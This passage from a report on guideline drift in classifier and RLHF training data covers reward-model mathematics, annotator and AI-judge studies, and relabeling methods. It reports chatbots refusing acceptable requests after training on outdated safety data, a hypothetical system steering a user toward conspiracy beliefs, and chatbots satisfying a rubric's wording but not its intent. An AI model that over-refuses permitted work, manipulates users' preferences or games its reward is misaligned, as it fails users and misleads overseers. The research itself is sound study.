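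1. The share of labels that favor the cautious answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.
2. The reward model fits this share with a gap of log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 in favor of the cautious answer.
3. The developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behavior. The usual penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting values. If the chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time and ends up giving the cautious one with probability *q*, training maximizes 0.20*q* − λ[*q* log(*q* / 0.5) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) / 0.5)], leaving out a constant.
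4. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = 0.20 / λ. With λ = 0.1, the right side is 2.0, so *q* is about 88%.

The small penalty turns a slight majority in the labels into a strong tendency in the chatbot, because dividing by λ = 0.1 makes the log-odds ten times as large. With λ = 1, the chatbot would give the cautious answer 55% of the time, the same as that answer's share of the labels.

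The next table repeats the calculation, with λ = 0.1, for other mixtures of old and new labels.

| Labels made under the new guideline | Labels that favor caution | Reward gap | Cautious answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.99% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

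As with an ordinary classifier trained on a mixed archive, the old behavior persists for a long time as new labels accumulate, then disappears quickly. The model's preference reverses at 60% new labels, not 50%, because the old guideline produced a more lopsided preference than the new one. A team that retrains when a quarter of its labels are new would see almost no change in this behavior and might conclude that the annotators had ignored the revision.

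The calculation assumes that only two answers are possible, that the reward model fits the average label exactly and has no information about which guideline produced each label, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The result also depends on the chatbot starting out equally likely to give either answer. If it initially gave the cautious answer 20% of the time, it would end up at 65%, not 88%. Real chatbots can write countless different answers, so the example explains the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preferences without a separate reward model, has the same optimum in this example, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

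Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same algebra to a different cause. They propose that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer more emotionally validating answers. In their illustration, this raises the preference for one answer from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. A chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would, after training with a penalty of 0.1, give that one 77% of the time. They present this as a hypothesis, without evidence that it has happened in any particular chatbot.

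Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's point about averaging also applies to guidelines. Hiring more annotators reduces random error, but not a shift that affects them all in the same direction. They therefore want studies of stress effects to control for changes in the annotators' instructions, which could produce the same sudden jump in the labels.

### Changing what people prefer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports the most complete experiment on how instructions affect rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple game in which they steered a vehicle across a grid. Players lost a point for each move, gained a point for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They were then shown pairs of short paths and chose the better one in each pair.

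People can judge a path through a game by its partial return, which is the points it collects, or by the quality of its decisions. The second standard is called regret, and it measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play. The two standards can conflict, just as buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten by regret, and gave ten others no such training. All three groups judged the same pairs. Both trained groups followed their standard significantly more closely than the untrained group did. In another experiment, with nine people per group, only the question changed. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?"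 moved them toward regret, but not significantly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted rewards to each group's choices and calculated the best behavior under those rewards. They counted this behavior as near-optimal if its score under the game's real rules was more than 90% of the way from random play to perfect play. Both new questions led to near-optimal behavior more often than the neutral question, and so did training in regret. Training in partial return made it less common, even though people had followed that standard closely. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from such choices. They judged all these differences by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

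This experiment covers every step from instructions to behavior while keeping the game's scoring rules fixed. It also shows that a guideline's wording can have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh a path's expected outcome, but it moved them significantly toward regret instead. The groups were small, and each participant learned only one set of instructions, whereas annotators at a company have to give up an old set when guidelines change. The experiment also used a game, so applying its result to chatbots is an inference.

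### Changing what AI judges prefer

Many developers now use a language model instead of human annotators, which makes it cheap to compare instructions. For *AIR* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers to the same prompts under six sets of instructions. They built the same number of preference pairs from each set of scores and used DPO to train a smaller model on each set of pairs. The table shows the trained models' average scores on five benchmarks.

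| Instructions to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time, no guideline | 43.5 |
| Compare two answers, no guideline | 41.5 |
| Compare two, explain the scores | 41.8 |
| Compare two, short guideline | 41.3 |
| Compare two, short guideline, explain | 41.2 |
| Compare two, detailed guideline, explain | 40.3 |
| (Model before this training) | 34.0 |

The detailed guideline produced the lowest score of the six, 3.1 points below the simplest instructions. But two of those points come from the difference between scoring one answer and comparing two, without any guideline. The fairest test of detail compares the short and detailed guidelines when the judge also explains its scores, and there they differ by only 0.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that a checklist restricts the judge too much. Language models also wrote the detailed guidelines, so the result may not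 apply to guidelines that experts have refined over years.

The experiment shows that changing only a judge's instructions can change the model trained on its preferences. It doesn't establish which definition that model learned, because the benchmarks test skills such as coding, mathematics and general chat. A model could perfectly follow a guideline that requires something else, such as brief refusals, and still lose points.

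A comparison with human annotators suggests the opposite. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from people who also received a guideline and notes on the task improved it by 1.1. Reward models trained on the experiment's three datasets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point advantage is barely larger than the initial differences. The notes covered how controversial a question was and which qualities a good answer should have, so the advantage cannot be attributed to the guideline alone.

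### Successive reward models at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and Meta repeatedly trained new reward models on all the rankings it had so far. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the same reply as the annotators, where guessing would give 50%.

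| Reward model trained on data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18, 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18, 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29, 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On stored conversations, each reward model was far less accurate on later batches than on the batches it was trained on. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy on later batches was between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. If any of the scored pairs were also in the training data, part of the gap comes from the model having been trained on them.

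Revised instructions could cause such a drop, because a reward model that has learned the old preferences would be wrong wherever the revision reversed them. But the drop is probably too large for this to be the main cause. Suppose the September model was equally accurate on all kinds of pairs, and a revision reversed the annotators' choice on a share *d* of them. Its accuracy would then fall from 72.5% by 45*d* percentage points. For accuracy to fall to 57.2%, the revision would have had to reverse about a third of all choices in less than a month. Nie and colleagues say they deliberately kept the guidelines consistent and changed them as little as possible.

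The first column of the table is also evidence against a large revision. Later reward models predicted the September choices about as accurately as earlier ones, or slightly more so. If the October guideline had contradicted the September one, training on both should have made them less accurate. However, a reward model might infer the period from the content, which weakens this evidence. For example, the characters learned to generate images during these months, and a reward model could apply newer preferences only to conversations that contain images.

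Changed content is the more likely explanation for most of the drop. Users brought up new subjects, and annotators were comparing replies from newer chatbots. But the instructions also changed somewhat. The questions annotators answered about each reply evolved in response to user feedback, new features and observed failures, although two core questions, about needless refusals and formulaic replies, stayed the same. Meta could separate the two causes by having annotators rejudge a sample of the September pairs under the December instructions.

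### Criteria that change during grading

Annotators may also change their standards because of the answers they see. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people use a tool that helps developers check a language model's output. The participants graded examples as good or bad, and the tool searched for automatic tests that agreed with the grades.

Shankar and colleagues use the term criteria drift for changes in people's grading criteria as they see more outputs. In their study, five of the nine participants reinterpreted their criteria, and five wanted to add new ones after seeing new kinds of mistakes. One task was to extract the names of entities from tweets, and two participants required the entities to be proper nouns. They first rejected any output that contained an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require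 only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Replacing "all" with "most" changes the definition, and the person who made the rule also made this revision. The earlier grades follow the old rule, but the stored data doesn't mark them as outdated. Grading for consistency, as one grader did twice, avoids mixing grades made under different rules, but the labels then no longer match the grader's own opinion.

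Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would let people settle on fixed criteria, because the criteria adapted to the outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are genuine or overreactions to the particular examples people see. Language models that write evaluation criteria show the same tendency, so fatigue and human forgetfulness can't be the whole cause. Developers have started to build tools that account for these changes. *ValiAssist* (2026), which helps programming instructors check AI-written feedback, lets them revise their criteria as they go and looks for contradictions among the criteria.

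If annotators' criteria depend on the outputs they see, each new version of a chatbot trained with RLHF may lead them to adjust their standards, even if nobody edits the guideline. Ordinary classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they don't produce the data that annotators label, as with a spam filter and e-mails. Such shifts could explain part of the drop between batches at Meta, though no one has tested this there. It is also unclear from one study of nine participants how common criteria drift is among professional annotators who work from long instructions.

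### Whether the ratings reflect preferences

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences that instructions can redirect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a real preference. In one public dataset, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated the harm of one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and that of a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

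Those are extreme cases. In 36% of pairs across the second dataset, the same person's ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. Some of those prompts really did differ in how harmful they were. For prompts with the same meaning, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

The inconsistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. A company could therefore change its labels as much by tightening its quality checks on annotators as by revising the guideline. Removing these annotators doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Somebody who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent, so the filter may partly favor annotators who give severe ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve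 a reward model.

Consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret the same word differently but each apply their own meaning reliably, which they can do for years. One annotator may understand "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. If a new guideline then defines "helpful" as informative, the rule changes for the second and third annotators but not for the first, and a team that looks only at the average will underestimate the change.

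Noise in test labels can hide differences between reward models. In one experiment at Meta, three annotators judged each pair. When the test used one of the three labels at random, trained reward models scored 59% to 60%, and an untrained one scored 59%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained models scored 71% and the untrained one scored 67%. A test set with one label per pair could also hide the effect of a revised guideline.

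### Written rubrics

Instead of asking for an overall preference, developers can have a judge score an answer on several written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call a set of such criteria a rubric. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

where *s*₁ is the score on the first criterion and *w*₁ its weight.

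Suppose the direct answer about ibuprofen scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for caution, and the referral to a pharmacist scores 0.3 and 1.0. With weights of 0.3 for usefulness and 0.7 for caution, the referral scores higher overall, 0.79 to 0.55. If the company swaps the weights, the direct answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.51. Changing the weights requires no new labels because the stored scores for each criterion are still valid, but changing the definition of "caution" would require new scores.

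Shan and Shao argue that a criterion's meaning can shift during training even when its text stays the same, for three reasons. As the chatbot improves, its answers change, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" separates different answers than before. The chatbot may also learn to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intent. Finally, developers may retrain the judge, which then applies the same words differently. They describe this account as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

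A stored answer's score changes only if the judge changes, which corresponds to annotator drift. If the judge is frozen, changes to the chatbot affect only which answers the judge scores, and perhaps how well those scores match what the developers wanted. One of the survey's main examples doesn't fit the claim well either, because the text of the system's criteria also changed, from a general demand for mathematical accuracy to a statement that the answer is 144.

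Shan and Shao propose measuring the shift by scoring a fixed set of answers at the start and again later, then subtracting the correlation between the two sets of scores from 1. The result is always zero for a frozen judge, so the measure can't detect a chatbot that exploits the wording. It would also miss a judge that becomes uniformly stricter, because the correlation is still 1 if every score falls by two points, even though many answers may now fail. Comparing average scores as well would reveal the stricter scoring.

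A reward model can also take the criterion as an input. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. The same two answers can then have opposite labels if, for example, one criterion asks for brevity and another for detail. In the ibuprofen example, such a model could learn that the first guideline leads to 80% and the second to 30%, instead of averaging them to 55%. This works only if the dataset records which guideline applied to each label. The best version agreed with the annotators 74% of the time when ties were excluded, so it often misjudged what a criterion required.

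### Revisions at AI companies

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a change in labeling priorities. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model had therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one evaluators used to judge InstructGPT. OpenAI had no second model trained under the later priorities, so the paper can't show how much the difference mattered.

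Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that safety data can become outdated as guidelines evolve. They tested a chatbot whose reward model had learned from outdated safety data, and it refused many acceptable requests. The researchers then added a second reward based on written rules, for example that a refusal should contain a short apology and not judge the user. A language model checks whether an answer meets each rule, and a simple formula adds the results to the old reward. Needless refusals fell by 10%, and safety improved.

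The old guideline did not necessarily cause the refusals. In another run by the same team, the annotators knew the current policies and had detailed instructions, yet the first chatbot trained on their labels refused every acceptable request in the test. This happened because the dataset had too few examples in which annotators had given a needless refusal a low rating. After the team fixed the data, the chatbot still refused about 15% of acceptable requests, compared with 3% for one trained with the rules.

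The rules also don't remove the old preferences. Mu and colleagues can refit the rules' weights in minutes on a laptop, but the old reward remains part of the total. In the ibuprofen example, the rules would have to favor the direct answer by more than 0.20 to outweigh the mixed labels, and by more than 1.39 if all the labels came from the old guideline.

In a more recent example, the twelfth version of Meta's chat characters used far too many emojis. Meta's measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%, meaning that people's conversations with the characters became shorter or less frequent. Nie and colleagues then adjusted the annotation guidelines, and emoji use returned to a more normal level over the next three versions, as intended. But Meta also changed the mix of training data at the same time and began to limit how strongly the chatbot could optimize for the reward model's score. Any of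 these three changes could have reduced the emojis. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, Meta would have had to label the same pairs under both versions of the guidelines, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the resulting chatbots.

According to Shan and Shao, reports on recent models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 describe using rubrics or similar criteria in training, but companies often document these practices only partially. OpenAI also has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and several lost their jobs for having AI do the work, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. When contractors do this, the labels may reflect a chatbot's interpretation of the guideline, and a revision to the guideline changes the data only to the extent that the chatbot follows it.

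Companies also write behavior specifications, which describe how their models should respond. Mu and colleagues describe a setup in which developers periodically fine-tune a chatbot to match an updated specification. Between those rounds, the chatbot's weights still reflect the earlier version. The date on a new specification therefore shows when the company's intentions changed, but the chatbot's answers may not change until the next round of training.

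## Which definition a classifier should follow

A model that still follows last year's guideline is wrong only if it should follow this year's. Calling its decisions errors assumes that the people who revised the guideline had the authority to do so and didn't make it worse. Some would say that a classifier should follow whatever rule is in force. Others would say that it should track what the people who wrote the rule wanted to find, or the considered judgment of the people its decisions affect.

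### The rule in force

The case for the current guideline depends on who answers for it.

1. When an organization makes decisions about other people, it should follow rules whose authors are accountable for them.
2. The authors of the guideline in force are accountable for it. The engineers who trained the model are not, and neither is anyone for a rule that the organization has withdrawn.
3. A classifier that makes such decisions should therefore follow the guideline in force.

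Law is the clearest example. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) argues that AI systems should comply with legal rules because, in a working democracy, these rules come from a public process, officials often have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts test the rules in real disputes. People who disagree about whether an act is wrong still have a procedure for settling whether it is lawful.

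Private guidelines meet few of these conditions, so the second premise is often doubtful. Kolt and colleagues point out that most alignment methods train AI systems on policies that companies write themselves, often with little public input or scrutiny. A defender can reply that accountability comes in degrees. A platform's users can at least read its current policy, complain about it and leave, whereas nobody answers for a forgotten set of labels from 2022. This reply supports following the current guideline over an outdated model, but it doesn't show that the guideline is good. Kolt and colleagues treat even compliance with the law as only a lower bound.

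### The thing behind the rule

On another view, a guideline is a measuring instrument.

1. People build a classifier to find something that exists whether or not a guideline describes it, such as a disease, a theft or a harm.
2. A guideline is a way of measuring that thing, and it can measure it well or badly.
3. Where the two come apart, a classifier that follows the guideline fails at its purpose, so it should track the thing itself.

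Social scientists have long dealt with this problem. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain that many computer systems are designed to measure a construct, which is something that can't be observed directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Developers have to infer it from things they can observe. Their method has construct reliability if it gives similar results at different times when the construct hasn't changed, and construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

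A classifier could predict its labels perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. US health programs for patients with complex needs often select people by their expected costs, but patients with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill as others. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

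Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. Four of them are especially useful for judging a revised guideline, for example one on harassment:

- **Content validity:** does the definition cover everything that harassment involves, and nothing else? A rule about rude words would miss a polite post that gives out someone's phone number.
- **Convergent validity:** do the labels agree with a measure that researchers have already validated, such as careful interviews with victims? Agreement with a classifier that shares the guideline's faults would be false comfort.
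- **Discriminant validity:** do the labels partly measure something else? If posts in one dialect get the label more often without being more abusive, the answer is yes.
- **Predictive validity:** do the labels predict what harassment tends to cause, such as people leaving the site?

These tests can show whether a revision made a guideline better or worse, which holding its writers accountable can't do. They work less well when people disagree about what the word means. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" if it has several, sometimes conflicting, theoretical understandings, and they argue that many debates about how to measure fairness are really debates about values. The same is probably true of harassment. Since a classifier learns about harm or theft only from labels, even one meant to track the thing itself follows somebody's beliefs about it. This is a small problem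 for theft, because most people agree on what it is, but a serious one for harm.

### The judgment of the people affected

If values are part of the definition, one can argue that they should be the values of the people who live with the result.

1. Whether something counts as harassment depends partly on the values of the people whom the decisions affect.
2. Those values change, and some of the changes come from experience and reflection.
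3. A classifier should therefore follow the judgments that these people endorse on reflection, and keep following them as they develop.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, defend a similar view of AI in general. They review evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing, and they would judge an AI system by how it influences people's preferences over time. In their view, changes in a person's preferences should be coherent, rest on good evidence, involve no manipulation, and be ones the person endorses on reflection.

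AI systems can change the judgments they are supposed to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction in the moment will convert him if it can act at least three times, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

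A content filter might change people's judgment in a similar way, but more slowly. If it removes nearly all serious insults, people may start to see mild ones as serious, much as the students in Levari and colleagues' experiment called more dots blue when blue dots became rare. Their new judgment would then support an even stricter filter. Kanwal and Tran's conditions rule out manipulation, but someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, and Bob would give different answers before and after his conversion.

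### Whether a redefined word keeps its subject

Calling one definition of harassment better than another assumes that both are about the same thing. Philosophers have debated a general version of this assumption since 1963, when P. F. Strawson criticized Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones. *The Old Problem Problem* quotes Strawson's objection that this is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". By the same reasoning, if a platform wants to know whether harassment is falling but redefines harassment along the way, it answers a different question.

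Philosophers who study conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts, have offered two main replies. Herman Cappelen argues that a topic can stay the same when what a word applies to changes. He points to how people report one another's views. For example, we can still say what someone thought about marriage in 1950, although the word now covers more couples. Others, such as Sally Haslanger, emphasize a word's function, so that it keeps its topic if it still serves the same purpose.

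*Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds both replies inadequate. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that Cappelen's reply works if the objection comes from ordinary judgments about what people are discussing, but fails against another version. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory answer.

The most useful proposal for classifiers may come from McPherson and Plunkett (2021), who suggest in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* that whether a redefined word keeps its topic should depend on what the people using it care about. They might care about communicating smoothly, talking about what mattered before, or drawing the same inferences. After a modest revision to the definition of harassment, a user who reads "no harassment" in a platform's rules will still understand roughly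 what to avoid, so the topic is the same for that purpose. But a researcher who compares prevalence over several years needs a lower figure to mean fewer posts of the same kind, and after the revision it may not. The platform can therefore reasonably keep the category's name in its rules but start a new series in its statistics.

### Four cases

The table shows which definition each view favors in four invented cases.

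| Change | Rule in force | Thing behind the rule | Judgment of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists sharpen a diagnosis | new, once the hospital adopts it | new, if it identifies the disease better | probably new |
| A platform relaxes a rule under political pressure | new, though its authority is weaker | old, if the posts do as much harm as before | depends on whose judgment counts |
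| A bank narrows "fraud" to pay fewer claims | new, unless a regulator's definition applies | old | probably old |
| Reviewers change their practice but not the text | unclear | whichever practice detects harm better | new, if the reviewers' change reflects a considered view that those affected share |

If specialists add a blood test to the diagnostic criteria because patients who test negative don't benefit from treatment, a model that still relies on symptoms alone is out of date. But more than one definition may be in force, as with sepsis.

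People can dispute the motives behind a real policy change such as Meta's, so suppose that a government openly threatens a platform with new taxes until it permits insults against a minority. The insults would hurt as much as before. The argument from accountability would also be weaker, because the policy's authors would be answering to the government rather than to their users. Even so, leaving the old model running would be a poor way to resist. Users would lose posts under a rule that is no longer in the policy and that nobody has taken responsibility for keeping. Employees who disagree could argue openly for the old rule, or keep measuring posts under the old definition and publish the results.

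In the bank's case, much of the conflict disappears if the bank treats who pays and whether someone deceived the customer as separate questions. A model that warns customers before they pay a scammer should be trained on records of deception, even if the bank no longer calls these cases fraud.

Reviewers who quietly stop flagging jokes between friends are like judges who come to read an old law differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators with judges and finds important differences. Courts develop precedents gradually, so they have time to review and correct them, while an annotator usually picks an answer without giving a reason.

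Buyl and colleagues also measured how annotators use this freedom. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles for chatbots. When at least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one public dataset and 14.4% in another. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since the principles came from elsewhere and the annotators may have had different standards. But with this much unexplained variation, a change in practice carries little authority by itself. Someone accountable should find out whether the reviewers have changed their minds or become careless, then either write the change into the guideline or correct it.

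### A changed view or an inconsistent one

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this problem by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each of the five sessions had 60 choices, and sessions were up to three days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts to make them harder to remember. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

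When people faced the same choice repeatedly, they went against their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were more consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other.

The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices. They sorted participants by how consistent their answers were and how much the factors behind their choices shifted between sessions. For the 153 people who were less stable than the median on both measures, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were more stable on both. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers used the same people's answers to form the groups.

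The trend over time is more informative. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made significantly more errors the further the test session was from the training session. For models trained on the second session, the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and for other participants the increases were smaller. Constant inconsistency would cause errors but would not make them increase over time, so some people's standards probably shifted. However, all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average, and the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients.

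A developer can use repeated items to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from change. Suppose a reviewer flags a certain kind of joke with probability *p*₁ in January and *p*₂ in June. If the answers are independent, two from January differ with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), and two from June with probability 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). One from each month differ with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-month rates from the between-month rate leaves

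(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

which is zero if the reviewer is inconsistent but hasn't changed. A reviewer who flags 90% of such jokes in January and 30% in June will give different answers to 18% of pairs within January, 42% within June and 66% across the two months. The difference is 66% − 30% = 36%, or 0.6². The estimate needs many repeats, and it will be too high if reviewers remember their answers from earlier in the same month. Keswani and colleagues' design allows the same comparison, since each repeated choice appeared twice per session.

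This method can show that a change happened but not whether it was a good one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. A tired reviewer who flags less every month is making a systematic error, which looks the same in the calculation as a considered change of mind. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell whether their more consistent participants, who relied on fewer features over time, were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't reveal the reasons for a change, so developers need to collect those too. A developer could show reviewers their old and new answers to the same joke and ask which one they stand by, and why.

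### How quickly to follow changing norms

Even if a change is genuine, a model could follow it too slowly or too quickly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this with equations and simulations of people who each have a personal AI assistant. In the simplest version, social conditions change at a constant speed *v*, and a person adapts to them at a rate *w*. The assistant stores an estimate of its user's values, updates it at a rate λ, and pulls the user toward that estimate with strength α. In the long run, the user's values lag behind social conditions by

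(*v* / *w*)(1 + α / λ).

The lag is twice as large as it would be without the assistant if α and λ are equal, and 11 times as large if the assistant updates ten times more slowly. For a frozen model, λ is zero and the lag keeps growing. A classifier would have this effect only to the extent that it influences what its users value.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its pull and updates faster when its user has fallen far behind. They acknowledge that rapid updates could make a real system swing back and forth. The proposal also requires a way to measure how far behind the user is. They assume in their equations that each set of social conditions has a best set of values, which people benefit from approaching. If the government's threat counted as one of those conditions on the platform that gave in to it, users who learned to accept the insults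 would count as better adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary.

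## Ways to keep a classifier in step with its definition

After an organization decides which definition its classifier should follow, it still has to update the label archive, the weights and the gold set to match. Storing more information with each label makes this easier, because a team can then correct only the labels that a revision affects. The team can also switch to a classifier that takes the current policy as input for every decision.

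### Recording the rule behind each label

The easiest precaution is to store the guideline's version number with every label. The labeling software can add it, so it takes no annotator time. When version 7 replaces version 6, the team can count how many labels follow each version, give the newer ones more weight, or pass the version to the model as an input. But the team can't tell from a version number which of the older labels are now wrong. If the only change in version 7 is to exempt insults between friends, the labels for threats are still correct, but the team has no quick way to find the insults that were between friends.

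Recording which guideline clause the annotator applied would help. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which annotators see a list of criteria but not the classes. For each text *x*, the annotator picks the criteria that apply, *h*(*x*). A table *r*, which the researchers control, assigns a class to each criterion, so the label is *r*(*h*(*x*)).

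Suppose a harassment guideline has separate clauses prohibiting threats, publishing phone numbers and insults between friends, and each post is stored with the clauses that apply to it. If a revision allows insults between friends, an engineer changes one entry in the table that maps clauses to labels, and every label that rests on that clause alone changes too. If the revision rewrites the clause on phone numbers, the posts filed under it are the first to reconsider. Clause records help least when a revision prohibits something new, because the affected posts are among those that no violation clause covered, which are usually the great majority of posts.

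Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method with four annotators, who classified 200 news sentences as subjective or objective using 12 criteria. The pair who chose criteria took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for the pair who chose a class directly. Agreement on the class was slightly lower for the pair who chose criteria (46 and 58 in the two batches, against 54 and 62, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their agreement on the criteria themselves was only 29 and 39.

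For 105 of the 200 sentences, the two annotators initially chose no criteria in common, although in 58 of those their criteria led to the same class. A search for items filed under one clause would therefore miss many that another annotator would have filed there. Ruggeri and colleagues expect clause records to reduce relabeling when a guideline changes, but their study kept the guideline fixed.

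Models can also assign the right class based on the wrong criterion. One model that learned from criteria correctly classified 3,461 of 4,000 comments as sexist or not sexist, but it chose the wrong criterion for 423 of those. If revised guidelines stopped counting one of those criteria as sexist, the model would misclassify some of these comments.

### Relabeling only the affected set

Lamaakal's method finds the affected set without running the new rule on every stored record. It has four steps.

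1. **Compare the rules.** A program represents each rule as a graph of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". It then lists the differences, such as a lower limit, an added condition, or an "and" that has become an "or".
2. **Trace the dependent records.** The system keeps each record's provenance, meaning the conditions and data that determined its label. It uses this to set aside records that the revision can't affect.
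3. **Relabel.** The program runs the new rule on the remaining records. Where the rule needs missing information or expert judgment, people label a selection of them.
4. **Repair the model.** The existing model trains further on the corrected records and on a sample of unaffected ones. The training penalty is *L*(repair) + λ*L*(stable), where a larger λ gives more weight to preserving decisions that are still correct.

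The second step relies on simple logic. Suppose a bank flags payments that are foreign or above 5,000, then lowers the limit to 3,000. A foreign payment stays flagged, because one true condition is enough for an "or". A domestic payment of 200 is below both limits, so its label can't change either. The program only has to recheck domestic payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000. In a rule that uses "and", one unchanged false condition is enough to keep the label the same. Lamaakal proves that a label can't change if such a condition blocks every path from the changed part of the rule to the final result. The program rechecks any record for which it can't establish this.

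Lamaakal's test collection, RuleShift-Bench, applies seven kinds of revision to four datasets, the largest with 6.4 million simulated mobile payments. The table gives averages over the five kinds that change a rule once without changing the data.

| Method | Accuracy | Records reprocessed | Affected records found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |
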